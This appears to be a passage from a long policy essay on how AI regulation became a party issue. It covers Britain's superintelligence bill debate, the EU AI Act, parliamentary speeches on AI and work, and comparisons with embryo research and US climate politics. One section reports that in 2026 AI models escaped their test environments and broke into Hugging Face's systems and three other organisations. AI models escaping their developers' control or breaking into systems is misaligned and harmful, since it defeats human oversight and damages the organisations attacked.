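Their explanations are compatible. Critch and Luke (2025) show in *A Critical Appraisal of Labour's AI Agenda* that the government presented AI mainly as a source of growth and better public services, and a government with that aim has reason to avoid a quarrel with the companies and the American president. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris. That month it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias from the institute's work, according to The Independent's *Government urged to bring forward AI regulations which put ‘humans at heart’*. The United States removed "safety" from the name of its own testing centre four months later.

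### Ministers against former ministers

Pressure for a law grew after AI models escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had compromised three organisations.

On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or getting around the human authorities responsible for it (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). Nobody can test a system that does not exist yet for this ability, so the bill would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could help someone build one.

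More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban on superintelligence. They came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, and 15 were former ministers (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government declined, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law without its help.

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers from several parties, called for a much wider AI law. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee complained that regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor stop a dangerous one. It wanted a single regulator, prior approval for high-risk systems and a ban on some uses. Sobel chairs the committee, so his bill and its report were not wholly independent signs of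 demand for legislation. Their aims differed, though, as the committee was mostly concerned with people's right to know when AI makes decisions about them and to challenge the result.

Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concentrated on frontier models. It lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or halt its release. The committee wanted a bill in the next session and a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. The regulator would be able to pause risky training as well as releases, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee's 11 members were seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Reform UK, the Greens and the Scottish National Party had no seats on it,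 so the report is not evidence of their views.

Ed Davey of the Liberal Democrats took the most distinctive position among party leaders. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reported that in September he called for a treaty to pause work on superintelligence and an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. According to Alencar's *Ed Davey calls for AI ‘pause’ as Burnham inks US-UK tech deal* (2026), the agency could be based in Britain.

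The Conservatives' position on AI has been less clear since they lost office. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill for a new AI authority in 2023 and again in 2025. Jonathan Berry, AI minister in the last Conservative government, later called for binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, but neither he nor Holmes was speaking for the party leadership.

The clearest division in Britain is therefore between people in office and people out of it. Labour promised a law in opposition and delayed it in government, as Lord Holmes complained. Berry wanted binding rules after he left the ministerial post from which he could have proposed them, and Jones urged Burnham to sign an international declaration after leaving the Cabinet. Former ministers are free to say what they like, which may partly explain the division. But they also know what the institute tells the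 government, so their concern deserves some weight.

### Burnham changes his mind

When Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to his plans, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* By September he was offering Britain as an "honest broker" that would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek global standards. He told the United Nations that elected governments must take the main decisions. Officials also threatened to legislate if companies hid new models from the government, LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported.

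But Burnham did not join a declaration led by Finland and Norway that called for human control and compulsory testing before release. More than 20 countries backed it, though the United States and China did not. Burnham said he wanted a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and having no further safeguards, and that he would assure President Trump of this.

His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thought there was too much "doomerism" in Westminster (PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026)). He also argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

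This is a poor argument. A lawyer told Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains on their material without a licence, but a developer with licences may train any model it likes. British copyright law also does little to restrict models that companies train abroad. Getty Images dropped part of its case against the AI company Stability AI because Getty had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

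On 29 November the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham. It warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, that this seemed to be speeding up development, and that nobody knew how far it would go. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham read from the letter the next day to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees. He said the world was at a "tipping point" and that humans must always keep control of AI.

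He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims for the agreement. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and independent experts should be able to check their work. The technology should serve the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

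Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, saw many of his committee's principles in Burnham's approach. Their aims overlap, but the committee wanted a regulator with the power to stop a company, whereas Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. The institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), but it still depends on companies to give it access.

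Party competition does not seem to have caused the change. Davey had called for a pause two months earlier but failed to persuade the government. Commentators instead credited the institute's letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, in which Burnham said the attackers had used AI. Because the institute works for the government and not a rival party, its warning went directly from the technical arena to the prime minister.

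### The European Union passes a law and reopens it

The European Union did legislate, but it left many of the hardest choices for later. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use, banning a few uses and classing a longer list as "high-risk", such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models did not fit that scheme because they can serve almost any use. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for developers of these models and approved its version in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

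The Act also needed the agreement of the member states. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. A liberal president led France, a social democrat led Germany in coalition with Greens and liberals, and a politician of the radical right led Italy. National industrial interests explain their alliance better than party politics does, since France and Germany each had a start-up building such models.

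Negotiators reached a compromise that December that would require all developers of general-purpose models to document them and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

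The European Parliament approved the final text of the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The four groups that usually supported such laws (the centre right, the social democrats, the liberals and the Greens) held about 490 seats, so at least 30 or so of the votes in favour came from further left or right. A majority this large would not have been possible if the main parties had chosen to fight an election over the law.

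The agreement came about partly because the Act did not specify what a safe developer must do. Independent experts set that out in a code of practice, with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Under the code, companies must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Choosing which dangers every company must assess is a political decision as well as a technical one, but no parliament voted on the list. Signing the code was voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, though both still had to obey the Act.

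The EU relied on its standards bodies to turn the AI Act's general duties for high-risk uses into technical requirements. The standards bodies fell behind, and companies complained that they could not prepare for rules whose details did not exist. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Only new legislation could change the deadlines, because they were part of the Act, so the dispute moved from engineers back to politicians. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on a delay. It did not cover the main duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

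Because of delegation, most politicians did not see what the law would cost until the deadline was close. By then, industry could present delay as a practical necessity, which is easier to defend than weaker protection. Voters had not asked for a delay. In *Great (public) expectations* (2025), Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, argues that Britain and the EU both moved towards lighter rules while the public favoured stricter ones.

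The British business committee would instead have ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide which risks are acceptable, while the institute supplies evidence and a regulator enforces the limits. This would make the decision about acceptable risk harder to hide, but a government that has avoided legislating for two years may not want to make it.

### What politicians in 33 parliaments said about AI and work

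*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers a wider set of countries, but only on the effect of AI on jobs and working life. It draws on 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of Britain, the United States, India, Brazil and many EU members.

The researchers first ran a broad search for terms connected with AI and automation in each language, because they could remove irrelevant speeches later but could not recover any the search had missed. The search returned 19,411 speeches, and they kept the 5,317 that connected AI with work. Of these, 3,076 did so directly, for example by discussing job losses or the monitoring of staff, while the rest made a looser connection, such as through productivity.

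Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did the sorting and coding. It received each speech in the original language, without the speaker's party or the study's hypotheses, and recorded whether the speaker presented AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, along with up to two proposed responses. The model agreed with a human coder on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 97.8% of 538 speeches. Agreement with a second person fell to 85.8% on 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty.

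| Proposed response | Examples | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Help for firms, infrastructure, a national AI strategy | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Limits on surveillance, a say for workers, moratoria | 21.8% |
| Training | Retraining, lifelong learning | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter hours | 2.3% |

Politicians argued about whether to speed up AI or control it, and talked less about compensation than earlier research on automation had led scholars to expect. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that people who have lost work to AI may not yet be numerous or organised enough to demand compensation.

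In a rougher analysis of the topics within each response, copyright and protection for creative work and the media made up the largest share of the material labelled "regulation", at 36.1%. Algorithmic management, the issue most specific to AI in the workplace, made up only 13.0%.

Parties hardly differed in how much they talked about AI and work, but they described it very differently.

| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Main response |
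|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about nine speeches in ten | Regulation |
| Greens | More often a threat than an opportunity | Evenly split between regulation and enablement |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement |
| Liberals, Christian democrats and conservatives | An opportunity in 80% to 86% of speeches, a threat in about a third | Enablement |
| Radical right | Close to the other parties of the right | Enablement |

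The percentages are estimates for speeches that expressed a clear view, adjusted for country and year. One speech could mention both threat and opportunity.

Surprisingly, radical-right parties mostly spoke of national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind. They could have campaigned against AI on behalf of workers exposed to automation, who are more likely to vote for them. The American populists who fought Trump over state AI laws took a different position, but they argued more about the power of technology companies than about jobs.

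Governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to favour investment, even after controlling for party family, country and year. Opposition parties spoke more about threats and regulation. This gap was smaller than the differences between party families. It fits the British case, where Labour's interest in binding rules faded after it won office, but it doesn't prove that taking office changes a party's view.

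The speeches studied, on AI and work, rose from only about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to about 0.6% in early 2026. The study does not measure views on frontier safety. Its search would have found a speech about a model escaping its developer's control, but the next step would have excluded it unless the speaker also mentioned work. A party can want every office to use AI and still want to ban superintelligence, as some of Sobel's Conservative supporters may. The data end before the escapes and cyberattacks of summer and autumn 2026.

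### What changes when there are more than two parties

Studies of party programmes suggest that parties fit AI into what they already stand for. Chueri and Törnberg draw on *New issue, old topics?*, Goldmann and Weissenbach's study of AI in the 2024 European elections, when they predict that the left will connect AI with protection for workers and the right will connect it with growth. They also cite research showing that parties often avoid a technological issue when no party has a reputation for handling it well. In the British manifestos of 2024, the Greens discussed AI's environmental impact and the Conservatives discussed innovation, consistent with each party's existing priorities.

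The number of parties affects what each one gains by taking a position. In the American midterms, voters whom Democrats turned against a Republican over data centres had only one other major party to choose. In a multiparty system, those voters might choose a third party, so a large party gains less from attacking its main rival. But a small party can benefit from a position that only a tenth of voters share. This may be why the strongest calls for restriction came from the radical left in the 33 parliaments and from the leader of the Liberal Democrats in Britain, while the larger parties' positions stayed closer together.

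Coalition government gives parties another reason for caution. A party that joins a cabinet has to defend what the cabinet decides, and one that hopes to join may avoid promises it would have to trade away. The German Greens were in the government that proposed codes of conduct for general-purpose models in 2023, so they were badly placed to campaign against the idea. In the European Parliament no party governs alone, and a social democrat and a liberal led the negotiations on the AI Act together, which makes it hard for any one party to claim credit for the Act or escape blame for it.

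The need to keep coalition partners happy may not fully explain why parties become more cautious in office. In Britain, Labour governs alone, yet it too became more cautious, so the responsibilities of government may matter more. Chueri and Törnberg did not compare coalitions with single-party governments, and they left out parties that support a government without joining it. The speeches they studied could still help to separate the two explanations. If coalitions encourage caution, small parties that join one should soften their language on AI more than parties that take office alone.

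## Embryo research and climate change, two earlier issues with opposite outcomes

The dispute over frontier AI is only a few years old, too recent to show whether political parties will settle on opposite sides. Britain's main parties have never competed over research on human embryos, which has been debated there since the early 1980s. Climate change has been disputed in the United States since the late 1980s and now divides Republicans from Democrats about as sharply as any issue.

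### The Warnock committee and the 14-day limit

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory, was born in 1978. IVF often produces more embryos than doctors can use, and scientists wanted to study the spare ones. In July 1982 Britain's Conservative government asked a committee of 16, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend rules. Health Secretary Kenneth Clarke later told MPs that there was no wide public controversy at that point (Hansard, 1990). The committee therefore started work before any party had a position to defend.

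The committee published its conclusions two years later in the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984). It asked how people ought to treat an embryo and declined to say when life begins because, it argued, any answer mixes fact with moral judgement. A majority of members recommended allowing licensed research until 14 days after fertilisation and making later research a crime.

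A ridge of cells called the primitive streak forms at about 15 days. This is the last stage at which an embryo can split into identical twins, so the committee took it as the start of individual development. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested a limit of 17 days instead, when the nervous system starts to develop, and a limit based on the capacity for pain could have been set at 22 or 23 days. The committee admitted that development is continuous, with no single biological dividing line, but it thought "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety".

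The 14-day limit on embryo research is easy to enforce because an inspector can check a laboratory's records without taking a view on the moral status of embryos. Under a rule against research on embryos "developed enough to matter", people would have had to argue about moral status again with every project. The limit also restricted scientists little at first, since they could not keep embryos alive for that long. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* describes how the debate revived decades later, after two laboratory studies in *Nature* and *Nature Cell Biology*.

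Three of the 16 experts opposed all experiments on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research, so nine supported the full recommendation.

### A majority for a ban that never became law

In February 1985, a bill from the Ulster Unionist MP Enoch Powell to ban embryo research passed its first major vote by 238 to 66. Conservative, Labour, Liberal and Scottish National Party MPs supported it, according to Hansard (1985). The Spectator (1985) wrote that the vote had probably destroyed the Warnock committee's compromise.

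But Powell's bill needed extra time in the House of Commons, which only the government could provide. The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985) reported that the Conservative chief whip and party chairman had voted for it while most of the Cabinet abstained, so the government was too divided to give it that time. The bill lapsed. Ken Hargreaves, a Conservative, tried again and complained that Britain must be the only Western country where bills with a huge majority failed "because of the tactics of the minority" (Hansard).

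Research remained legal in the meantime because no law dealt with it. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, and ministers later said they knew of no embryo research done without its approval. The delay helped the researchers, who could cite five years of supervised work by the time Parliament decided.

### The free votes of 1990

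In most votes at Westminster, party managers called whips tell MPs how to vote, but they give no instruction in a free vote. MPs had described embryo research as a matter of individual conscience since an early debate on the Warnock proposals (Hansard, 1984).

The government's bill offered Parliament two alternative clauses, one allowing research under licence and the other banning it. The Scientist's *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo* called this a "neat sidestep". The House of Lords chose to allow research. Geoffrey Howe, the Leader of the House of Commons, proposed amendments that would restore the ban. He did so regardless of his own opinion, to give the Commons the same choice. He also arranged for all MPs to debate the question, because a small committee could not reflect the range of views.

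MPs rejected the ban in April 1990 by 364 votes to 193. According to Hansard, Clarke had told them that the government took "no collective stance". Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, Labour leader Neil Kinnock and Liberal Democrat leader Paddy Ashdown voted against the ban, while Thatcher's home secretary, David Waddington, voted for it.

Support for a ban had fallen by only 45 votes since 1985, while opposition had grown by almost 300. Fewer than half of all MPs had voted on Powell's bill, so the result was little guide to the views of the rest, and the 1987 election had since changed the membership. Some MPs may have changed their minds, but many of the 364 who opposed a ban had not voted, or had not been in Parliament, five years before.

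Because MPs had a free vote, a defeat would not have counted against the government, so the opposition had nothing to gain from one. The free vote also spared both main parties a public split. *Party rules* (2008), an article from the Labour-linked organisation Progressive Britain, argues that the choice of issues for free votes often depends more on "calculations of party advantage" than on fixed rules. MPs had voted under party instructions on capital punishment in 1948 and 1956, though it is at least as much a matter of conscience as embryo research.

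The parties still differed under the free vote. Conservatives divided fairly evenly over the ban, while most Labour MPs opposed it. Marsh (2011) discusses research by Philip Cowley and Mark Stuart in *Divisions in the Conservative Party on Conscience Issues*. They found that votes on such issues still largely follow party lines. But in 1990 neither party asked voters to support it because of its members' views on embryos.

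### Handing individual decisions to a regulator

The 1990 act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to license clinics and research projects. The Warnock committee had wanted a body independent of government, with a chair from outside medicine and science, and inspectors to visit laboratories. Clarke also made a political case to MPs, saying that if ministers approved the research, they and Parliament would be in "a permanently difficult position" whenever somebody demanded that they take a side on a scientific question.

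Parliament set the 14-day limit and the permitted purposes, such as treating infertility and detecting genetic disease, and the authority applied these rules to each project. Anyone who objected to a particular experiment could therefore complain to the regulator but could not blame a minister for the decision. The authority still had to submit its code of practice to ministers, who also appointed its members.

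Changes to the law itself went back to Parliament. In December 2000 MPs voted on whether to allow embryo research into serious diseases. Yvette Cooper, a Labour health minister, said it was "not a party political issue" and noted that a Conservative government had taken the 1990 act through Parliament (Hansard). In 2005 a Commons committee still judged the Warnock approach the "most ethically sound and pragmatic solution", according to Times Higher Education's *UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Report on Human Reproductive Technologies* (2005).

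Three years later MPs voted 336 to 176 against a ban on embryos that combine human and animal material. Labour Prime Minister Gordon Brown and Conservative leader David Cameron opposed the ban, while three Catholic members of Brown's Cabinet voted for it, according to a BBC report preserved by News Sniffer.

### What opponents say the settlement excluded

A 14-day limit is not a compromise for someone who believes that an embryo is a person from fertilisation. The three members of the Warnock committee who opposed all experiments argued that it was wrong to create something with the potential to become a person and then deliberately destroy it. They also predicted that scientists would press for more embryos and a later limit. In 2000 Parliament did widen the permitted purposes of research, which The Christian Institute's *Human Cloning vote* describes as legalising cloning for research.

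Critics also objected to the term "pre-embryo", which some researchers had begun to use for an embryo younger than 14 days. The Spectator (1986) argued that the term was dishonest to the extent that it hid the continuity of human development. The criticism has some merit, because the term suggested that biology had settled a question the committee had called partly moral.

Other complaints were about democracy. By 1988 supporters of a ban could cite "substantial and sustained majorities" in several sessions of Parliament (Hansard, *The Unborn Child*, 1988), yet no ban had become law. Ian Paisley, the Northern Irish unionist leader, wanted the health secretary to answer to MPs for these decisions. Frank Field, a Labour MP, proposed allowing research on spare embryos and banning the creation of embryos "purely and solely for research", but the act allowed both.

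The free votes also had limits. In 1990 the government told its MPs how to vote on the bill's final stage, and Brown's government cited that precedent in 2008, according to Downing Street Says' *Embryology Bill* (2008). UK Parliament's *Free Votes On The Human Fertilisation And Embryology Bill* (2008), a motion from the Labour MP David Taylor, protested that Labour members would have no free vote at the later stages. MPs could vote against a clause on grounds of conscience, but then had to support the whole bill or defy their party.

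Voters had even less choice, because no main party promised a ban on embryo research and anyone who wanted one had to find out what each local candidate thought.

### How American climate policy became partisan

In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president that year, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". As president he signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, and the Senate approved it without a recorded vote. The convention set no binding limits on emissions, so Republicans and Democrats had agreed to a treaty that required very little of the United States.

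Votes in Congress show how the agreement ended.

| Year | Proposal | Result | Party pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Senate resolution against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the economy | 95–0 | No division |
| 2003 | Senate bill to cap emissions, from Republican John McCain and Democrat Joe Lieberman | 43–55 | Six Republicans in favour |
| 2009 | House bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits | 219–212 | Eight Republicans in favour, 44 Democrats against |
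| 2022 | Senate vote on the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidised clean energy | 51–50 | No Republicans in favour, no Democrats against |

Public opinion on climate change also divided further along party lines. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views of Global Warming* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) analysed ten years of Gallup polls. In 2001, 60% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2010 the figures were 70% and 29%, widening the gap from 11 points to 41.

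### Competing explanations for the divide

Many scholars blame organised industry. Oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions, and it publicly questioned the science even after its own technical advisers had accepted the basic case for human influence on the climate. Industry lobbying helps explain why Congress did so little, but it explains the party divide less well, because the lobby was strongest around 1997, when senators of both parties voted the same way. By 2009 several large companies, including General Electric and Duke Energy, were asking for a cap on emissions, while Republicans were moving further against one.

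Another explanation is that voters responded to cues from politicians. Al Gore, the Democratic candidate for president in 2000, became the best-known campaigner on the issue. Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, found that news coverage carried more messages about climate from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones, and that Republican doubt tended to grow after the Democratic messages. A reaction against Democratic politicians would fit the events of 2008, when McCain ran for president promising to cap emissions even though Republican voters were already far more doubtful than Democrats.

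Climate policy also became tied to taxation and the size of government. President Clinton proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels in 1993, and the House passed it in a budget bill that no Republican supported. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay 2014) tested the link in an experiment. Among Republicans, 22% accepted a scientific statement about future warming after reading about a remedy based on regulation, compared with 55% when the remedy relied on the free market. Because the science was the same in both cases, some of the doubt was about the remedy.

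But a market remedy did not guarantee Republican support. In 1990 Bush backed a trading scheme for the pollution that causes acid rain, and the Senate passed the bill containing it by 89 to 11. The 2009 climate bill used much the same mechanism but won only eight Republican votes in the House. It would have affected far more of the economy, though, and by then the parties had moved further apart on most subjects.

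This wider separation suggests that some of the change came from sorting, with people moving to the party that already shares their views. If conservatives who doubted climate science left the Democrats and environmentalists left the Republicans, the gap would widen without anyone changing their mind. Gallup interviewed different people in each poll, so its figures cannot rule this out. Surveys that follow the same people for years are a better test.

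Primary elections then made it harder for politicians to break with their party on climate. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, proposed a carbon tax in 2009 and lost his primary by a wide margin the next year. He had also voted for the unpopular bank bailout, so climate was not the only cause, but other Republicans had little reason to run the same risk.

The link to taxation and government probably best explains why climate divided Americans along existing party lines, and the leaders' signals probably best explain why the division grew so quickly. Neither depended on industry persuading anyone, though industry money made it riskier for a Republican to break ranks. By 2025 the division no longer depended on a new tax. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act cut back the 2022 clean energy subsidies without a single Democratic vote. This was the same package from which senators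 had removed the ban on state AI laws.

### Why the outcomes differed

The two issues differed in several ways that could have affected how parties treated them.

| | Embryo research in Britain | Climate change in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | Licensing falls on clinics and laboratories; a ban would also have hurt patients | Limits on emissions fall on fuel producers, drivers and households, and some regions pay much more than others |
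| How visible the harm is | Everyone knows that research destroys embryos, but people disagree about whether that is a harm | Damage builds up slowly, and it takes specialists to link a particular flood or heatwave to emissions |
| Party ties of interested groups | Churches and medical bodies both had allies in each main party | Fossil fuel companies mostly support Republicans, and environmental groups mostly support Democrats |
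| Technical line | 14 days | No natural threshold, since every extra tonne adds to warming |

The distribution of costs and the groups' party ties seem to matter most. No British region depended economically on embryo research, and few voters would have faced higher taxes or bills whichever side won. An American limit on emissions determines how much coal miners and drivers must give up, a question close to those the parties already argue about. However, the party ties may partly result from the partisan divide, since a company has more reason to favour one party once the other wants to regulate it.

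The visibility of harm is a weaker explanation. British MPs disagreed about whether destroying an embryo was a harm at all, and no evidence could settle the question, yet they did not divide by party. The 14-day line helped them write a law, but it could not produce agreement by itself. According to *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*, an American government report proposed the same limit in 1979, five years before the Warnock committee did, but the limit never became US law.

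That failure points to a larger problem with the comparison, which is that the two cases differ in country as well as issue. A British government can refuse time to a bill it dislikes, draft alternative clauses and allow its MPs a free vote. Members of Congress are formally free to vote as they like on every issue, so party leaders cannot mark one as non-partisan by declaring a free vote. American candidates must also win primaries, where a small number of committed party supporters can punish them for compromising.

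Embryo research in the United States and climate change in Britain offer a rough check, and they suggest that the country mattered at least as much as the issue. American parties divided over embryo research. When President George W. Bush vetoed wider federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2006, most House Republicans supported him and almost no Democrats did. Britain passed its Climate Change Act in 2008 with only a handful of MPs voting against it. But British agreement on climate weakened as the costs became clearer, and in 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act.

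## Whether politicisation is a matter of degree, and how partisan AI has become

Politicisation can look like a matter of degree, as when Americans gradually divided over climate change, or like a change of kind, as when a House of Commons vote is whipped rather than free. How partisan AI seems depends partly on which view one takes. Republican and Democratic voters differ moderately on most questions about AI, while most members of Congress with a public record on it have taken a side.

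### An index of politicisation

Hutter and Grande (2014), in *Politicizing Europe in the National Electoral Arena*, treated politicisation as a matter of degree. They followed arguments over European integration in the election campaigns of five countries from 1970 to 2010, and combined salience, polarisation and actor expansion into one index:

politicisation = salience × (polarisation + actor expansion)

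The figures come from articles published in one leading newspaper per country in the two months before each election (Lobo and Karremans, *Revisiting the politicization of the EU*). The researchers reduced the text to "core sentences", each of which links a political actor to an issue or to another actor. Hutter's *Methodological Appendix* (2016) defines salience in a campaign as the share of all core sentences that concern Europe. If 200 of a campaign's 1,000 core sentences are about Europe, salience is 0.2.

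The formula multiplies salience by the sum of polarisation and actor expansion. An issue that nobody mentions therefore scores zero, however bitterly a few specialists disagree about it, while a high value for either polarisation or actor expansion can offset a low value for the other. The four invented disputes below all get the same score. The last column shows what they would score if the formula multiplied all three components.

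| Invented dispute | Salience | Polarisation | Actor expansion | Index | Product of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad debate | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.014 |
| Narrow feud | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.014 |
| Even mixture | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| Wide agreement | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 |

Many kinds of people take part in the broad debate and nearly agree, while the few people in the narrow feud are far apart. A government could probably settle the debate with a modest law, but it might have to choose a side in the feud. The wide agreement also scores 0.16, even though it involves no dispute and so would not count as politicised for researchers who require all three components. Multiplying the three components would correct that, but the index still would not distinguish the debate from the feud. Hutter's appendix reduces the problem by listing the components separately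 for every election beside the index.

The index is still useful because it can record partial and temporary change. Lobo and Karremans report that Hutter, Grande and Kriesi found that the politicisation of Europe came in bursts that varied by country, with no steady trend. A yes-or-no measure would have missed this pattern. But other teams measure politicisation differently, so their results are hard to compare.

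### Changes that a score can miss

According to an openDemocracy review of his book *Why We Hate Politics*, the British political scientist Colin Hay describes politicisation as a series of moves. An issue begins in the realm of necessity, where people believe nobody has a choice about it. It can then move into the private sphere, then the public sphere and finally the governmental sphere. Depoliticisation reverses these moves, for example when ministers hand a decision to a semi-independent body.

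Someone who says that nothing can stop AI places it in the realm of necessity. AI is a private matter when an office worker decides whether to use a chatbot, a public one when employees of AI companies sign an open letter about its pace, and a governmental one when California passes SB 53. Each move between these realms changes who can make the decision, whereas more newspaper coverage alone does not. But Hay's account also involves degree, since the review describes politicisation as more intense with each move.

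A bigger difficulty is that none of Hay's spheres is specific to party politics. Embryo research in Britain and climate change in the United States both reached the governmental sphere, but only climate change divided the main parties. The classified American test of frontier models is also in the governmental sphere, although few outsiders know enough about it to argue over it.

Other researchers therefore look for the point at which the main parties take up an issue. Christoffer Green-Pedersen found that European integration remained little politicised in Denmark, despite a radical-right party, because the mainstream parties had no incentive to compete over it. Wiesner describes a broader threshold. If politics is seen as a space with borders, an action outside it matters only once it becomes visible to governments, parties and the main news media. She warns that this view overlooks people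 who are still trying to get an issue noticed.

Hutter and Kriesi combined the two views in a study of election campaigns in 15 European countries, treating an issue's entry into a campaign as a change of kind and its politicisation within the campaign as a matter of degree. They left actor expansion out of their measure because an issue that gets into a national campaign has, by definition, already drawn in many actors. They measured salience and polarisation within the campaign, arguing that an issue needs both to shape competition between parties.

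The same approach suits AI, as long as each component is measured separately in each arena. But the threshold is somewhat imprecise. Labour and the Conservatives differed over AI regulation in their 2024 manifestos, but neither emphasised the difference. Researchers also have to decide how many of a party's politicians must agree before the party counts as having taken a side.

### Most members of Congress with a record on AI have picked a side

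In June 2026 the American news site NOTUS published a survey of congressional views on AI. The journalist Anusha Mathur collected public statements and bills from as many members as possible, then classed each member as generally positive, generally critical or mixed. She was likely to class members as critical if they sponsored the GUARDRAILS Act, which would protect state AI laws, and as positive if they called for deregulation to speed up AI.

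Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% in each party took the opposite view.

The article gives a total of 256 members, but its party figures (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255. A difference of one member would change either percentage by less than a point. A bigger limitation is that the survey covers less than half of Congress, because members who talk about AI often enough to be classified may have firmer views than those who don't.

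Mathur calls the method "inherently subjective" and emailed every member to check the results. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements. Democratic offices in particular objected to the word "critical", and about a dozen Democrats, about 9% of the party's members in the survey, moved out of that group. Without those moves, the critical share among Democrats would have been close to 70%, similar to the positive share among Republicans.

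Dave Min of California was one of those who moved. He had said he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not deal with AI's challenges, but his reply to NOTUS also praised its "tremendous innovation". Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to positive. Some Democrats may have worried about campaign money from the AI industry, and others may have had mixed views that their public statements didn't show. Either way, Republicans seemed more comfortable with their party's side.

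The three labels also combine several questions. A member could be enthusiastic about the technology and still sponsor the GUARDRAILS Act out of a belief in states' rights, and someone who wants faster permits for data centres might also want compulsory safety tests. The labels don't show how far apart the groups are, either. No Republican who spoke to Mathur opposed all regulation, and most of the Democrats she spoke to said they wanted to protect consumers, not to hold the companies back.

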